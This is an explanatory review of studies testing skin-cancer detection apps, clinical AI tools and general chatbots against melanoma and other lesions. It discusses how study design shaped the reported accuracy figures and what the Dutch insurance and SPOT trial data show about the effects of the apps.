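The test was easier than real use in at least one way. Wolf and colleagues discarded 202 of their initial 390 pictures because of poor quality, features that could identify the patient, or missing information. They also left out lesions with an uncertain diagnosis and moles with moderately or severely abnormal cells, which are some of the hardest to tell from melanoma.

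An app that detects 7% of melanomas, as App 3 did, has about a one in four chance of missing every melanoma in a sample of 20. The app that detected none in the 2026 Northwestern study may therefore be no worse than App 3 was in 2013.

### The BMJ review of 2020

A BMJ review by Freeman and colleagues covered nine studies of six named apps and several unnamed ones. Only Wolf and colleagues' study and a 2014 Australian study by Chadwick and colleagues used existing photographs. In the other seven, researchers photographed patients' lesions with the app itself, though clinicians still chose the lesions in most of the nine studies.

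The review's lowest score came from the Australian study, in which SkinScan rated none of the five melanomas as high risk. It also rated none of the ten harmless moles as high risk, so its specificity was 100%. If medium ratings are also counted as alarms, the app caught one melanoma and flagged four of the harmless moles.

The BMJ later corrected the review by Freeman and colleagues, which had listed SkinScan as still on sale in Europe. According to the correction, SkinScan was a predecessor of SkinVision and unrelated to TeleSkin's skinScan. The 0% figure therefore belongs to a discontinued product. The reviewers found no published peer-reviewed study of TeleSkin's app, which was on sale, so its accuracy was unknown.

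SkinVision's best-known result is a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%, for its revised version with patients' answers included. These figures come from a single Dutch study, although the review's summary mentions three studies and 267 lesions alongside them. In that study, the app flagged 28 of 35 concerning lesions and cleared 57 of 73 benign ones. The 35 included 16 basal cell carcinomas, eight actinic keratoses and only three melanomas, so the 80% is very weak evidence of how well the app detects melanoma.

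A German study of SkinVision's original version included more melanomas, but the app's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which ones are counted. The app flagged 19 of 26, or 73%. According to Chuchu and colleagues, the study started with 40 melanomas and excluded 14 because the pictures were poor or the app's verdict was unusable. If the app had missed all 14, its sensitivity would have been 48%.

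The German researchers took several photographs of each lesion and excluded lesions for which the app gave sharply conflicting ratings or a tie. These exclusions are evidence of a problem, because someone at home who takes one picture would see only one of those ratings and have no reason to doubt it.

### Why the BMJ reviewers expected worse in real use

Freeman and colleagues gave another reason to expect lower accuracy outside a study. Many of the studies included only pigmented lesions, the kind the apps were most likely to recognize. The results of those studies therefore don't apply to squamous cell carcinoma or to melanomas without pigment, which make up 2% to 8% of all melanomas.

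Some researchers also tried up to ten times to get an acceptable picture of a lesion, and an ordinary user may well give up sooner.

Moderate-risk results were another difficulty. SkinVision told people who got one to consult a doctor, while an app called Mole Detective told them to monitor the spot and schedule an annual dermatology appointment. The reviewers expected people's responses to such advice, which an accuracy study can't measure, to depend on how cautious they were, and expected that some people with cancer would not see a specialist.

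The study closest to everyday use supports the reviewers' pessimism, though it was small. Visitors to a skin cancer awareness day at three Dutch university medical centers picked the lesions they wanted checked, and researchers photographed those lesions with SkinVision. The app gave no rating for 90 of the 199 lesions. Of the rest, it rated as high risk six of the nine that experts judged cancerous or precancerous and 39 of the 100 they judged benign. No biopsies were done to confirm the experts' judgments, so some of the ratings counted as errors may have been correct.

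A newer study of SkinVision, published after the reviewers had finished their search, reported a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 78.3%. Freeman and colleagues doubted these results because of how some of the lesions were chosen. Of the 285 concerning lesions, 90 were melanomas in users of the app. These were included only if the app had already rated them as high or moderate risk, so it was unlikely to miss them in the study.

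This objection is sound, but it doesn't account for most of the improvement. A sensitivity of 95.1% means that the app missed 14 lesions. Even if all 14 were among the other 195, the app caught 181 of those, or 93%. The remaining doubts matter more. Experts had taken those 195 pictures in clinics, and a dermatologist had judged each of the 6,000 benign lesions from a single online picture, without a biopsy or follow-up. Some of them could have been melanomas that both the dermatologist and the app missed.

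The reviewers concluded that the apps had not shown enough promise to recommend, and they criticized the European approval process. Their review is still a standard reference, and *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, from 2026, relies on it to advise against using apps alone to diagnose melanoma. Doctors were therefore judging current products largely by studies of apps from the 2010s, which is one reason a new test was useful.

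### The Memorial Sloan Kettering test of 2022

In April 2022 the British Journal of Dermatology published a test of apps by a team at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which later supplied some of the patients for the Northwestern study. "We downloaded every app we could find", the dermatologist Veronica Rotemberg says in the center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*. The apps were 59% accurate on average, but the test used only 35 pictures, which anyone can view in ISIC Archive's *Consumer AI apps*.

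Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right, which can hide missed cancers, as with the hypothetical app that cleared everything. In Wolf and colleagues' 2013 test, App 3 missed 55 of 59 melanomas but was right on 64% of the lesions it judged, because most of them were benign and it cleared nearly everything. The dermatologist missed one melanoma but was right on only 53%. App 3 was the most dangerous of the four services tested, yet it had the highest accuracy. So we can't tell from the 59% alone how many melanomas the apps in the 2022 test missed.

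Rotemberg says the apps tended to miss melanomas, whereas the team had worried that they would call everything melanoma and cause needless biopsies. In an interview, Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*, Rotemberg adds that many of the apps also had fairly low specificity, meaning they often flagged lesions that weren't melanoma. Both findings could be true if the apps were bad at telling pictures of melanoma from the others, as the automated apps were in 2013.

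Rotemberg called the study an initial one with a small number of images. The results might change with a larger sample across all skin tones and diseases, Rotemberg said, and other researchers should test the apps independently. With so few images, each app's accuracy is uncertain. If an app gets 21 of 35 pictures right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. Averaging over many apps doesn't fully remove this uncertainty, because they all judged the same pictures, and a few unusually hard ones would lower every score.

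Practical Dermatology also attributes to this study a much lower accuracy of 6% on diagnoses that an algorithm had not seen in training. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, that figure comes from a different paper, in The Lancet Digital Health, about algorithms that research teams had entered in a 2019 competition, not consumer apps.

### Why the scores don't form a trend

The table below puts these results beside the Northwestern ones. It also includes the 2026 test by Shah and Agarwal.

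| Test | AI products | Lesions or pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, 2013 | 3, unnamed | 188, with 60 melanomas | 7% to 70% | 37% to 94% |
| SkinScan, 2014 | 1 | 15, with 5 melanomas | 0% | 100% |
| SkinVision with questions, 2017 (new photographs) | 1 | 108, with 35 concerning lesions | 80% | 78% |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, 2022 | all the team could find | 35 | average accuracy of 59% | – |
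| Shah and Agarwal, 2026 | 4, including ChatGPT | 102, half of them malignant | 46.6% on average | 72.1% on average |
| Northwestern, 2026, all concerning lesions | 10, unnamed | 193, with 83 concerning lesions | 42.2% to 96.4% | 0% to 80% |
| Northwestern, 2026, melanoma only | the same 10 | 20 melanomas | 0% to 100% | – |

The rise in the highest figure in the sensitivity column, from 70% in 2013 to 96% in 2026, does not show that the best apps improved. The app with 96% sensitivity flagged nearly everything, and any developer could have reached that figure in 2013 by lowering the cut-off. The ranges also cover different numbers of apps. A group of ten will usually have a higher best score and a lower worst score than a group of three, even if apps in general haven't changed.

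The apps were mostly different products. By 2020, two of the six that Freeman and colleagues could name had left the market, and two more seemed to be unavailable. The Pittsburgh and Northwestern researchers both withheld the apps' names, so nobody else can check whether any app appears in both tests.

The studies also used different lesions. Wolf and colleagues tested whether the apps could separate melanomas from benign pigmented lesions with a clear diagnosis, while the Northwestern set included other cancers and precancers. The original SkinVision dropped from 73% to 26% on a broader mix of lesions, which suggests that the choice of lesions can matter more than the choice of app.

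The results also depended on what counted as a correct answer. Shah and Agarwal found that the four products they tested named the right diagnosis only 22% of the time. On the same pictures, the products did much better when they only had to separate benign from malignant lesions. Half of the lesions were malignant, so the average sensitivity and specificity work out to an accuracy of 59%. This matches the 2022 figure, probably by coincidence, since the two teams used different pictures.

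The photographs differed between studies. Wolf and colleagues used archived photographs after discarding more than half of them, while Dutch researchers took pictures with the app and kept them regardless of quality. Higher scores on the archived photographs therefore wouldn't have meant that an app was better.

The BMJ review contains one fair test of an app's progress, in which the old and new versions were run on the same pictures and scored the same way. On the German study's pictures, SkinVision's original version flagged 19 of 26 melanomas and its revised version flagged 23, while false alarms rose from 20 to 25 among 118 benign lesions. The improvement looks real, but it rests on four more melanomas flagged, in a set that was already missing the 14 excluded melanomas.

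## How better-tested skin AI performs in clinics and against doctors

The ten apps could have failed because the task is beyond current AI or because these products do it badly. Studies of better-documented tools suggest that some AI systems can tell cancers from harmless lesions about as well as doctors. But even well-tested clinical tools fall far short of 80% specificity on lesions that doctors already find suspicious, so the difficulty of the Northwestern test explains part of the failure.

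### SkinVision on clinic patients

Sangers and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer Screening*, prospectively enrolled adults with at least one suspicious lesion and tested SkinVision on them. The app rated each lesion after a clinical diagnosis but before a biopsy, so the pictures were almost certainly taken in a clinic, not at home. The researchers compared the app's ratings with the biopsy result or, if there was none, a dermatologist's diagnosis. The app's maker funded the study through an unrestricted grant but had no role in the design, analysis or writing.

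Across 785 lesions, the app had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 70.4%. That works out to about 36 missed lesions out of 275 concerning ones. The app would have failed both Northwestern targets, though it came close on sensitivity.

The researchers also had the app rate 367 benign control lesions. It correctly cleared 80.1% of these, but only 45.5% of the benign lesions that had looked suspicious. The same app can therefore meet or miss an 80% specificity target depending on which benign lesions researchers choose, which supports the earlier point that the Northwestern study probably understated the apps' specificity on ordinary moles.

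Sensitivity also varied by phone, at 91.0% on an iPhone and 83.0% on an Android device. The Northwestern team uploaded stored photographs, so its test could not detect such a difference.

SkinVision did worse in another prospective study, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022). The study tested the app on 1,204 pigmented lesions at Swiss hospitals and reported sensitivities from 41.3% to 83.3%. The app also flagged many lesions unnecessarily.

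### One app, tested by doctors and then by users

A team at the Medical University of Graz tested the Austrian app SkinScreener twice, first in its own clinic and then on pictures from ordinary users.

In *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*, Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues (2023) enrolled 238 patients. At least two dermatologists examined each lesion, and another photographed it with an ordinary phone from about 15 centimeters away. The better of two algorithms had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 94.9% on 552 lesions.

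Those scores would easily meet both Northwestern targets, but the benign lesions were much easier to classify. If both dermatologists thought a lesion was harmless, nobody biopsied it. Pathologists examined 165 lesions in the whole study, and only one, a scar, was benign. The specificity figure therefore comes almost entirely from lesions that didn't worry the doctors. The team also counted atypical moles as lesions the app should flag, although most of these never become cancer.

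The later study, *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment* (Kränke, Efferl and colleagues, 2025), was retrospective and used 1,428 pictures that users had taken themselves in the summer of 2021. There were no biopsies, and the reference standard was the majority view of three dermatologists who rated the risk from the same pictures. The study had no funding, but one author worked for the app's maker, medaia, during the study, and another, who was one of the three dermatologists, joined the company afterwards.

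This time the sensitivity was 76.9% and the specificity 80.9%. The app cleared 71 of about 307 lesions that the dermatologists thought needed an examination. The dermatologists agreed with about 236 of its 450 alarms. These figures measure agreement with doctors who had only a photograph, so if the app cleared a melanoma that also looked harmless to them, that would count as correct.

The senior dermatologist later reviewed the 71 apparent misses, this time knowing the app's ratings, and agreed with the app on 22. Dropping those 22 would raise the app's sensitivity to about 83%, but this isn't a fair correction because rechecking only the apparent misses can't lower the sensitivity.

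Kränke and colleagues suggest that the app did worse than in the clinic because users' pictures were more often overexposed or had artifacts. That is plausible, but the reference standard and the mix of lesions also changed, so home photography may not explain the whole 20-point drop in sensitivity. The team also excluded blurred pictures, lesions in skin folds or near the nose and ears, and people with dark brown skin, so the app could do even worse on the full range of pictures that users take.

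The app cleared almost a quarter of the lesions dermatologists wanted to see, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that people without medical training can use such apps reliably.

### Tools for clinics

DERM+, from the London company Skin Analytics, analyzes pictures taken by a phone with a dermoscopic lens attached. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues presented a prospective study of the tool at a dermatology conference in March 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), every patient had at least one lesion due for biopsy, and pathologists made the diagnoses. The lesions were therefore similar to those in the Northwestern study. The team photographed 1,074 lesions, and 992 of the pictures passed the tool's quality check.

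DERM+ flagged 93.7% of the melanomas (118 of 126), all 102 squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2% of the basal cell carcinomas. Because it was tested on so many melanomas, its melanoma result is much more precise than any in the Northwestern study, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 97%. But the tool cleared only 117 of 479 benign lesions, a specificity of 24.4%, which doesn't support the researchers' claim that it identifies benign lesions "with a high degree of diagnostic accuracy".

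So DERM+ would have missed the 80% specificity target by more than 55 percentage points. Other tools also have low specificity. DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors, measures optical properties of the skin instead of analyzing a photograph. According to Innolitics (2024), it had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% in its main study. The algorithm that Marchetti and colleagues tested at Memorial Sloan Kettering had won an international competition with 3,308 teams, but its specificity was only somewhat higher than DermaSensor's.

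| Tool, tested on suspicious lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM+ | 93.7% for melanoma | 24.4% |
| DermaSensor | 95.5% for three main skin cancers | 20.7% |
| Algorithm tested by Marchetti and colleagues | 96.8% for melanoma | 37.4% |
| SkinVision, tested by Sangers and colleagues | 86.9% for all concerning lesions in the study | 45.5% |
| The two Northwestern apps that caught every melanoma | 100% for melanoma | 15% at most |

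The studies used different patients and definitions, so we can't use the table to rank the tools. But it suggests that an app with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on biopsied lesions would have beaten several well-tested clinical products. The failure of all ten apps to meet both targets is therefore weaker evidence of bad engineering than it first seems. One app's failure to detect any of the 20 melanomas is stronger evidence, because no tool in these clinical studies performed nearly that badly.

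A clinic can accept low specificity because a doctor sees the patient anyway. If DERM+ wrongly flags a suspicious lesion, the lesion simply stays on the biopsy list. Some false alarms can also be useful. In a DermaSensor study covered by Dermatology Times (2025), dermatologists actively managed or treated 59.5% of the lesions that the device had wrongly flagged. Someone alone at home has no doctor to tell which false alarms involve lesions that still need care.

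The tool's advice against biopsy is harder to accept. If doctors in the DERM+ study had always followed it, they would have avoided 117 unnecessary biopsies but missed eight melanomas, about one for every 15 biopsies avoided. Few doctors would make that trade on lesions they already found worrying. The tool would probably be more useful when patients first bring in their lesions, because more of those are plainly harmless and easier to clear.

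Some phone-based tools for doctors have done well. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 review, describes a prospective study by Papachristou and colleagues in which primary care doctors used one to assess possible melanomas. The tool had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96, which means it scored a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen other lesion 96% of the time. It also detected every invasive melanoma in the study.

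### AI against 652 physicians

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot et al., 2026) compared three AI systems with 652 physicians, using 1,117 cases from an existing dermoscopy test. Each case included an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and some patient history. Each time physicians took the test, they got 100 of the cases and chose among nine diagnostic categories.

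Luc Thomas, one of the researchers, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that earlier contests had been "kind of unfair to human beings". Many had covered only melanomas and moles, while this one also included other cancers, harmless lookalikes and rare tumors such as Merkel cell carcinoma.

Two of the AI systems were versions of PanDerm, a dermatology model introduced in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). Its developers first trained it on more than two million skin images without diagnostic labels, so it could learn general visual patterns before learning to diagnose. The third system was an older type of neural network.

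| Reader | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photograph and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The most experienced physicians beat every AI system, but they beat the best one, a version of PanDerm, by only two points. It did about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience.

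PanDerm did better than the average physician on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a specificity of 94% for PanDerm and 65% for the physicians. PanDerm's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies that its sensitivity was only about 70% and that it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. At that cut-off, it would have met Northwestern's specificity target but fallen far short of the sensitivity target. Its AUC was 0.91, however, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more cancers but raised more false alarms.

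The physicians' balanced accuracy of 0.65 implies an average sensitivity of about 65%. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, writes that physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. On average, they seem to have raised more false alarms without catching more cancers than PanDerm, although the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity of all.

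The physicians judged images on a screen, which is harder than examining a patient. They were mostly French, with a median age of 33, and few of the patients had darker skin. Thomas doubts that larger training sets will bring AI up to the level of experts. That prediction seems risky, given that the gap was two points and the model was from 2024.

### General chatbots

People can also show a mole to a general chatbot. The strongest recent test of this is *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026), which gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all 656 photographs in the Stanford collection. Shah and Agarwal used 102 of the same photographs. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, and the collection has roughly equal numbers of photographs showing light, medium and dark skin.

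The researchers asked each chatbot for its three most likely diagnoses and counted an alarm if any of the three was a cancer. ChatGPT raised false alarms on about 279 of the 485 benign lesions (a specificity of 42.5%) and Gemini on about 374 (22.9%). This rule is harsh, because a careful dermatologist who has to name three possibilities for a lesion that needed a biopsy will often include a cancer. Gemini was better at naming the correct diagnosis, but it was less accurate on cancers in the darkest skin group than in the other two. Telling the chatbots the patient's skin type didn't measurably help.

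Other tests have found nearly the opposite problem, with many missed cancers and few false alarms. *From ABCD to AI* had chatbots label each of 100 close-up photographs benign or malignant. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each caught 24 of the 50 malignant lesions, and Grok 4 caught 26. Twenty of the malignant lesions were missed by all three. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each raised nine false alarms, and Gemini 3 raised three.

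The models and pictures were different, but the wording of the question probably explains some of the contrast. Asking for three possible diagnoses makes a cancer warning more likely, as a low cut-off does in an app. A user who asks "could this be cancer?" may get a more alarming answer than one who asks "what is this?" about the same photograph.

The best chatbot scores come from an easier task. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 435 ordinary photographs of melanomas and moles. The model's sensitivity was 90.6% and its specificity 79.4%, almost exactly what the Northwestern team required. But the set included no other cancers or lookalikes. The melanoma patients were also 25 years older on average than those with moles, so signs of aging in the surrounding skin may have helped the model tell the two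 apart.

A chatbot that is good at recognizing melanoma can be poor at recognizing other skin cancers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* covers basal cell carcinoma and conditions that look like it. On ordinary photographs, ChatGPT-5 recognized 63.4% of the carcinomas, Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 46.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 23.1%.

These results date quickly. Even Bhagwat and colleagues collected their answers in February and March 2026.

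### Why apps do worse than the best research systems

None of the studies above examined the internal workings of the ten apps in the Northwestern study. Researchers have shown that several problems reduce the accuracy of skin AI in general, but we can only infer whether any of them affected a particular app.

**Unfamiliar pictures and patients.** Algorithms are often less accurate on new data. *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, a 2026 conference poster, shows this for a clinical tool called DEXI. At a cut-off that gave 90.0% sensitivity and 85.0% specificity on its own test set, DEXI's sensitivity fell to 77.8% in a new group of high-risk patients, while its specificity was similar at 86.5%. The tool therefore missed about twice as large a share of the cancers in the new group.

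*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reported a larger drop. It examined a 2019 competition in which 64 teams submitted algorithms for dermoscopic images. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on a well-known set of Vienna images and 58.8% on Barcelona images that the organizers had chosen to be more like everyday practice. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each diagnostic category, averaged across the categories.

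The median algorithm's accuracy was 68% on the Vienna images and 49% on the Barcelona images, and it fell to 42% when the Barcelona set included conditions missing from the training data. Harder and messier pictures caused most of the drop. The training data included pictures from both cities, so an unfamiliar hospital doesn't fully explain it.

Rikhye and colleagues (2024), a team from Google and Stanford, found that differences in which skin conditions appear in the data contributed more to this kind of drop than differences in how people took the pictures, which often get the blame. If that holds for consumer apps, better camera guidance will help less than developers might hope. The ten apps' training pictures probably differ from phone photographs, but this is unproven because nobody outside the companies knows what the apps were trained on.

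**Conditions missing from the training data.** A standard classifier divides its confidence among the diagnoses it was trained on, so one trained on only eight kinds of lesion will usually label a scar as one of the eight. In the Lancet Digital Health study, the 25 best algorithms labeled 47% of the images from untrained categories as malignant. Most of these conditions were harmless, such as scars and inflamed skin. The most common wrong diagnosis was basal cell carcinoma, which is also pink.

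The organizers asked the teams to build algorithms that would recognize when a condition was unfamiliar. The winning team added its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to the training data, but its algorithm still flagged only 1.6% of the images of unfamiliar conditions. In a comparison on some of the test images, dermatologists were right about these conditions 26% of the time, compared with 6% for the algorithms. On familiar conditions, the three best algorithms often did better than the dermatologists, scoring 91% to their 70% on basal cell carcinoma, for example.

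This problem is well established for research algorithms, and it should matter a lot at home, where people may scan insect bites and eczema. It probably explains less of the Northwestern result, because doctors seldom biopsy them. An app trained only on moles and melanomas could still have misjudged the study's other cancers.

**Unusual-looking lesions.** The same algorithms correctly classified 71% of melanomas with brown pigment but 46% of those without it. They correctly classified 82% of moles without a surface crust but 35% of those with one. ChatGPT-5 had a similar weakness, recognizing 81.4% of basal cell carcinomas without a crust but only 35.9% of crusted ones. In the SkinScreener study, scratch marks and red areas caused some of the false alarms. Memorial Sloan Kettering also lists stray hairs as a problem, but in the competition results hair made little difference except for actinic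 keratosis.

In pictures from one source, the 25 best algorithms missed every melanoma, as one app did in the Northwestern study, but correctly identified 99% of moles. Combalia and colleagues think this probably reflects the uneven mix of diagnoses from different sources. An algorithm can learn that pictures with a certain look are nearly always moles, and then mistake a rare melanoma with that look for a mole. Something similar could have happened in the app, but nobody has tested this.

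**No dermoscopy or patient history.** Dermoscopy helps doctors find melanoma, so an app working from an ordinary photograph probably lacks useful information. But AI doesn't automatically benefit from dermoscopy. When ChatGPT-4o judged dermoscopic images instead of ordinary photographs, its sensitivity rose to 96.5%, but its specificity fell from 79.4% to 53.7%.

The evidence on patient history is mixed too. In the 2019 competition, algorithms that also used the patient's age, sex and lesion location averaged 56% accuracy, against 50% for those that used images alone. But only 16 of the 64 teams submitted algorithms that used patient data, and they may have been the stronger teams. PanDerm became less accurate when it was also given patient data and an ordinary photograph. Anriot and colleagues think this is probably because the photographs were taken from farther away than the close-ups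 in its training data. That would also be a problem for phone apps.

In the study covered by Dermatology Times, raising DermaSensor's cut-off increased its specificity to 67.2% but reduced its sensitivity to 86.4%. A very low cut-off is the simplest explanation for why two apps in the Northwestern study flagged nearly everything, although the researchers saw only the apps' verdicts, not the underlying scores.

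The weakest app flagged 42% of the concerning lesions. It also flagged at least 20% of the benign ones, since no app in the study had a specificity above 80%. Because its verdicts barely separated the two groups, a badly chosen cut-off can't be the whole explanation, and changing it would be unlikely to fix the problem. A better network might. On identical cases, Anriot and colleagues' older network was right 56.7% of the time and the image-only version of PanDerm 72.2%, but the developers of the ten apps would have to disclose which kind they use.

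## What happens when people are given an app

Accuracy tests don't show whether an app gets people with cancer treated sooner. The best evidence on that comes from the Netherlands, where insurers began paying for SkinVision in 2019 and researchers at Erasmus MC, a Rotterdam hospital, have studied the outcomes.

### Users and non-users in Dutch insurance records

In 2019 the insurer CZ offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults. About 48,000 installed it, and 20,777 completed at least one assessment. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* compares 18,960 of these users with 56,880 similar people who had not used the app.

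Within a year, 6.0% of users had an insurance claim for a skin cancer or precancer, compared with 4.6% of non-users. The gap was much wider for moles and other benign growths, at 5.9% compared with 1.7%. For every 1,000 users, that is 14 more people with a claim for a cancer or precancer and 42 more with a claim for a benign growth. GPs also did more than twice as many biopsies and excisions on users, and skin care cost €65 per user compared with €43 per non-user. The researchers put the cost of each additional cancer or precancer at €2,567, of which €1,843 went on benign lesions.

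Those cost figures hold only if the app caused the difference, which this kind of study can't show. Someone who has noticed a changing spot has a reason both to download an app and to see a doctor. Some changing spots are cancer but most are benign, so a group of such people will have more cancers than average and many more benign lesions. Both numbers would be higher among app users even if the app gave random answers. The researchers could match people on recorded characteristics such as age and sex, but insurance records don't show who is worried about a mole.

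The results are good evidence that worry contributed to users' extra claims for benign lesions. Nearly 12,000 users got only low-risk ratings, so the app gave them no reason to see a doctor. Yet 3.5% of them had a benign claim, compared with 1.7% of their matched non-users. If worry added the same 1.8 percentage points among all users, it would account for a little under half of the total gap in benign claims. Much of the rest probably came from high-risk ratings, since 9.9% of users who got at least one had a benign claim. This split is rough, because those users may have had odder-looking spots and been more worried from the start.

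Among users with only low-risk ratings, 4.3% also had a cancer or precancer, about the same as the 4.0% among their matched non-users. So people who got only reassuring ratings didn't have less skin cancer than average. But the records don't link claims to photographs, and some of these people may have had cancer in a spot they never scanned.

The dermatologists who reviewed the AI's ratings downgraded a third of the 15,083 high-risk ratings and upgraded 2.8% of the low-risk ones.

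### The SPOT trial

A randomized trial deals with the problem of worried users by spreading them evenly between the groups. The Erasmus MC team ran one, called SPOT, with customers of DSW, a non-profit insurer in the Rotterdam area. The team invited about 226,000 adults, according to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, which covers lead researcher Marlies Wakkee's presentation at a 2026 conference in Prague. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, a preprint and the fullest write-up, reports that 19,009 joined between August and December 2021. The researchers randomly assigned three-fifths of them to 12 months of free access to SkinVision and the rest to usual care.

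The investigators expected more skin cancer diagnoses and fewer claims for benign lesions in the app group, according to the trial's entry in the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen. The prediction about benign lesions was wrong, and the one about cancer diagnoses remains unproven.

| Within 12 months | Offered the app | Not offered the app | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
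| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Precancers, as reported by MDedge | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Claims for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% | below 0.001 |
| Average cost per participant | €63 | €47 | below 0.001 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the last two differences are statistically significant. The app group also had more surgical procedures.

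The precancer row probably covers both cancers and precancers. MDedge reports a combined rate of 6.7% for all participants, which is the average of 6.9% and 6.3% when weighted for the larger app group.

The trial neither established nor ruled out an increase in skin cancer diagnoses among people offered the app. The preprint reports 305 people with skin cancer in the app group and 171 in the smaller control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 fewer to 8.5 more people with cancer per 1,000 offered the app. The upper end would be a large benefit if those cancers needed finding. MDedge's statement that people with the app were "no more likely" to be diagnosed with skin cancer is therefore a little too strong.

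This comparison shows even less about melanoma. The reported rates correspond to roughly 30 people with melanoma in the app group and 23 in the control group. With so few cases, even if the app had halved melanoma diagnoses or raised them by 40%, the difference would still look like chance.

Wakkee told the conference that the team had been "a bit flabbergasted", and suggested that the study itself may have prompted people in the control group to see their GP. They knew it was about checking skin lesions, and the researchers had told them to see their GP about any that worried them. To support this explanation, the team compared everyone in the trial with more than 200,000 people who had not responded to the invitation. Participants were nearly three times as likely to have a cancer or precancer diagnosed (6.7% against 2.4%).

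This shows that the volunteers were unusual, but not that the trial prompted them to see a doctor, because people who already had a suspicious spot would have been more likely to sign up. Either way, the control group was probably more alert to skin cancer than the general public, and an app adds less for people who are already getting their spots checked. If Wakkee is right, telling people to show a worrying spot to their GP may find most of the same cancers as the app, with fewer visits for benign spots. SPOT can't settle this because it had no third group that received neither the app nor the advice.

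The trial counted everyone offered the app, including people who never opened it. That is the right way to judge an insurer's offer, but it makes the effect on actual users look smaller. This may partly explain why the differences were so much smaller than in the earlier study. Benign claims were about 3.5 times as common among users as non-users in the CZ records, but only 1.5 times as common in the app group in SPOT. Worried people probably also made the app's effect in the earlier study look larger than it was.

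SkinVision and DSW paid for the trial, although the researchers initiated and designed it. The preprint concludes that offering the app nationwide "with its current accuracy" is not the best strategy and suggests trying it in higher-risk groups. The CZ study gives a reason for caution about that suggestion, because among people with a previous skin cancer or precancer, app users had fewer skin cancer claims than non-users. They also had fewer claims for unrelated skin conditions, so they may simply have been people who saw dermatologists less.

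In the second phase, the control group also gets a year of free access, and then the researchers track diagnoses in both groups for two years. (According to MDedge, both groups get the app in the second year, but the register mentions only the control group.) The team plans to use the national pathology database to count melanomas that the app missed, which would be very useful. But once the control group has the app, the researchers can no longer compare people who have had it with people who haven't, so the trial is unlikely to show whether the app saves lives.

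### Who would stay at home after a low-risk verdict?

SPOT offered an app to people who mostly had no appointment booked, so the app could easily lead to more doctor's visits but had few to prevent. For someone who has already decided to see a doctor, a high-risk result changes little, but a low-risk result might lead them to cancel. Wakkee's team now wants to study the app's use in this second group.

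So far, it has run a small pilot. Wakkee told the Prague audience that researchers asked 50 patients who wanted to see a GP about a lesion what they would do after a low-risk rating, and that half said they would stay at home. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023), the published version, reports that the study enrolled 50 patients at three Dutch practices. But the "half" was 15 of the 28 patients who had both a benign lesion and a low-risk rating, the group who could most safely have stayed at home.

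The 15 were 43% of the 35 patients with benign lesions. An average Dutch GP has about 177 consultations for benign skin lesions a year, so the app might prevent about 76 of those visits if patients did as they said. But only 28 people answered, so the true share who would cancel could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters.

The pilot provides almost no evidence about the dangerous case, a patient with cancer who gets a low-risk rating. The app flagged nine of the ten cancers and precancers. The one it missed was an actinic keratosis, a precancer, and that patient would have gone to the GP anyway. One patient is too few to show that people with missed cancers would still seek care.

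People may also act differently from how they answer a questionnaire. In a single real case, a person who declined to join the pilot had already used the app on their own, received a low-risk rating and no longer saw a reason to visit the GP. The team is running a follow-up study of actual behavior.

Only 22 of the 50 patients in the pilot managed to use the app alone. Another 24 needed help from a researcher, friend or relative, often because the lesion was hard to reach, and in four cases nobody could get a rating. SkinVision funded the study.

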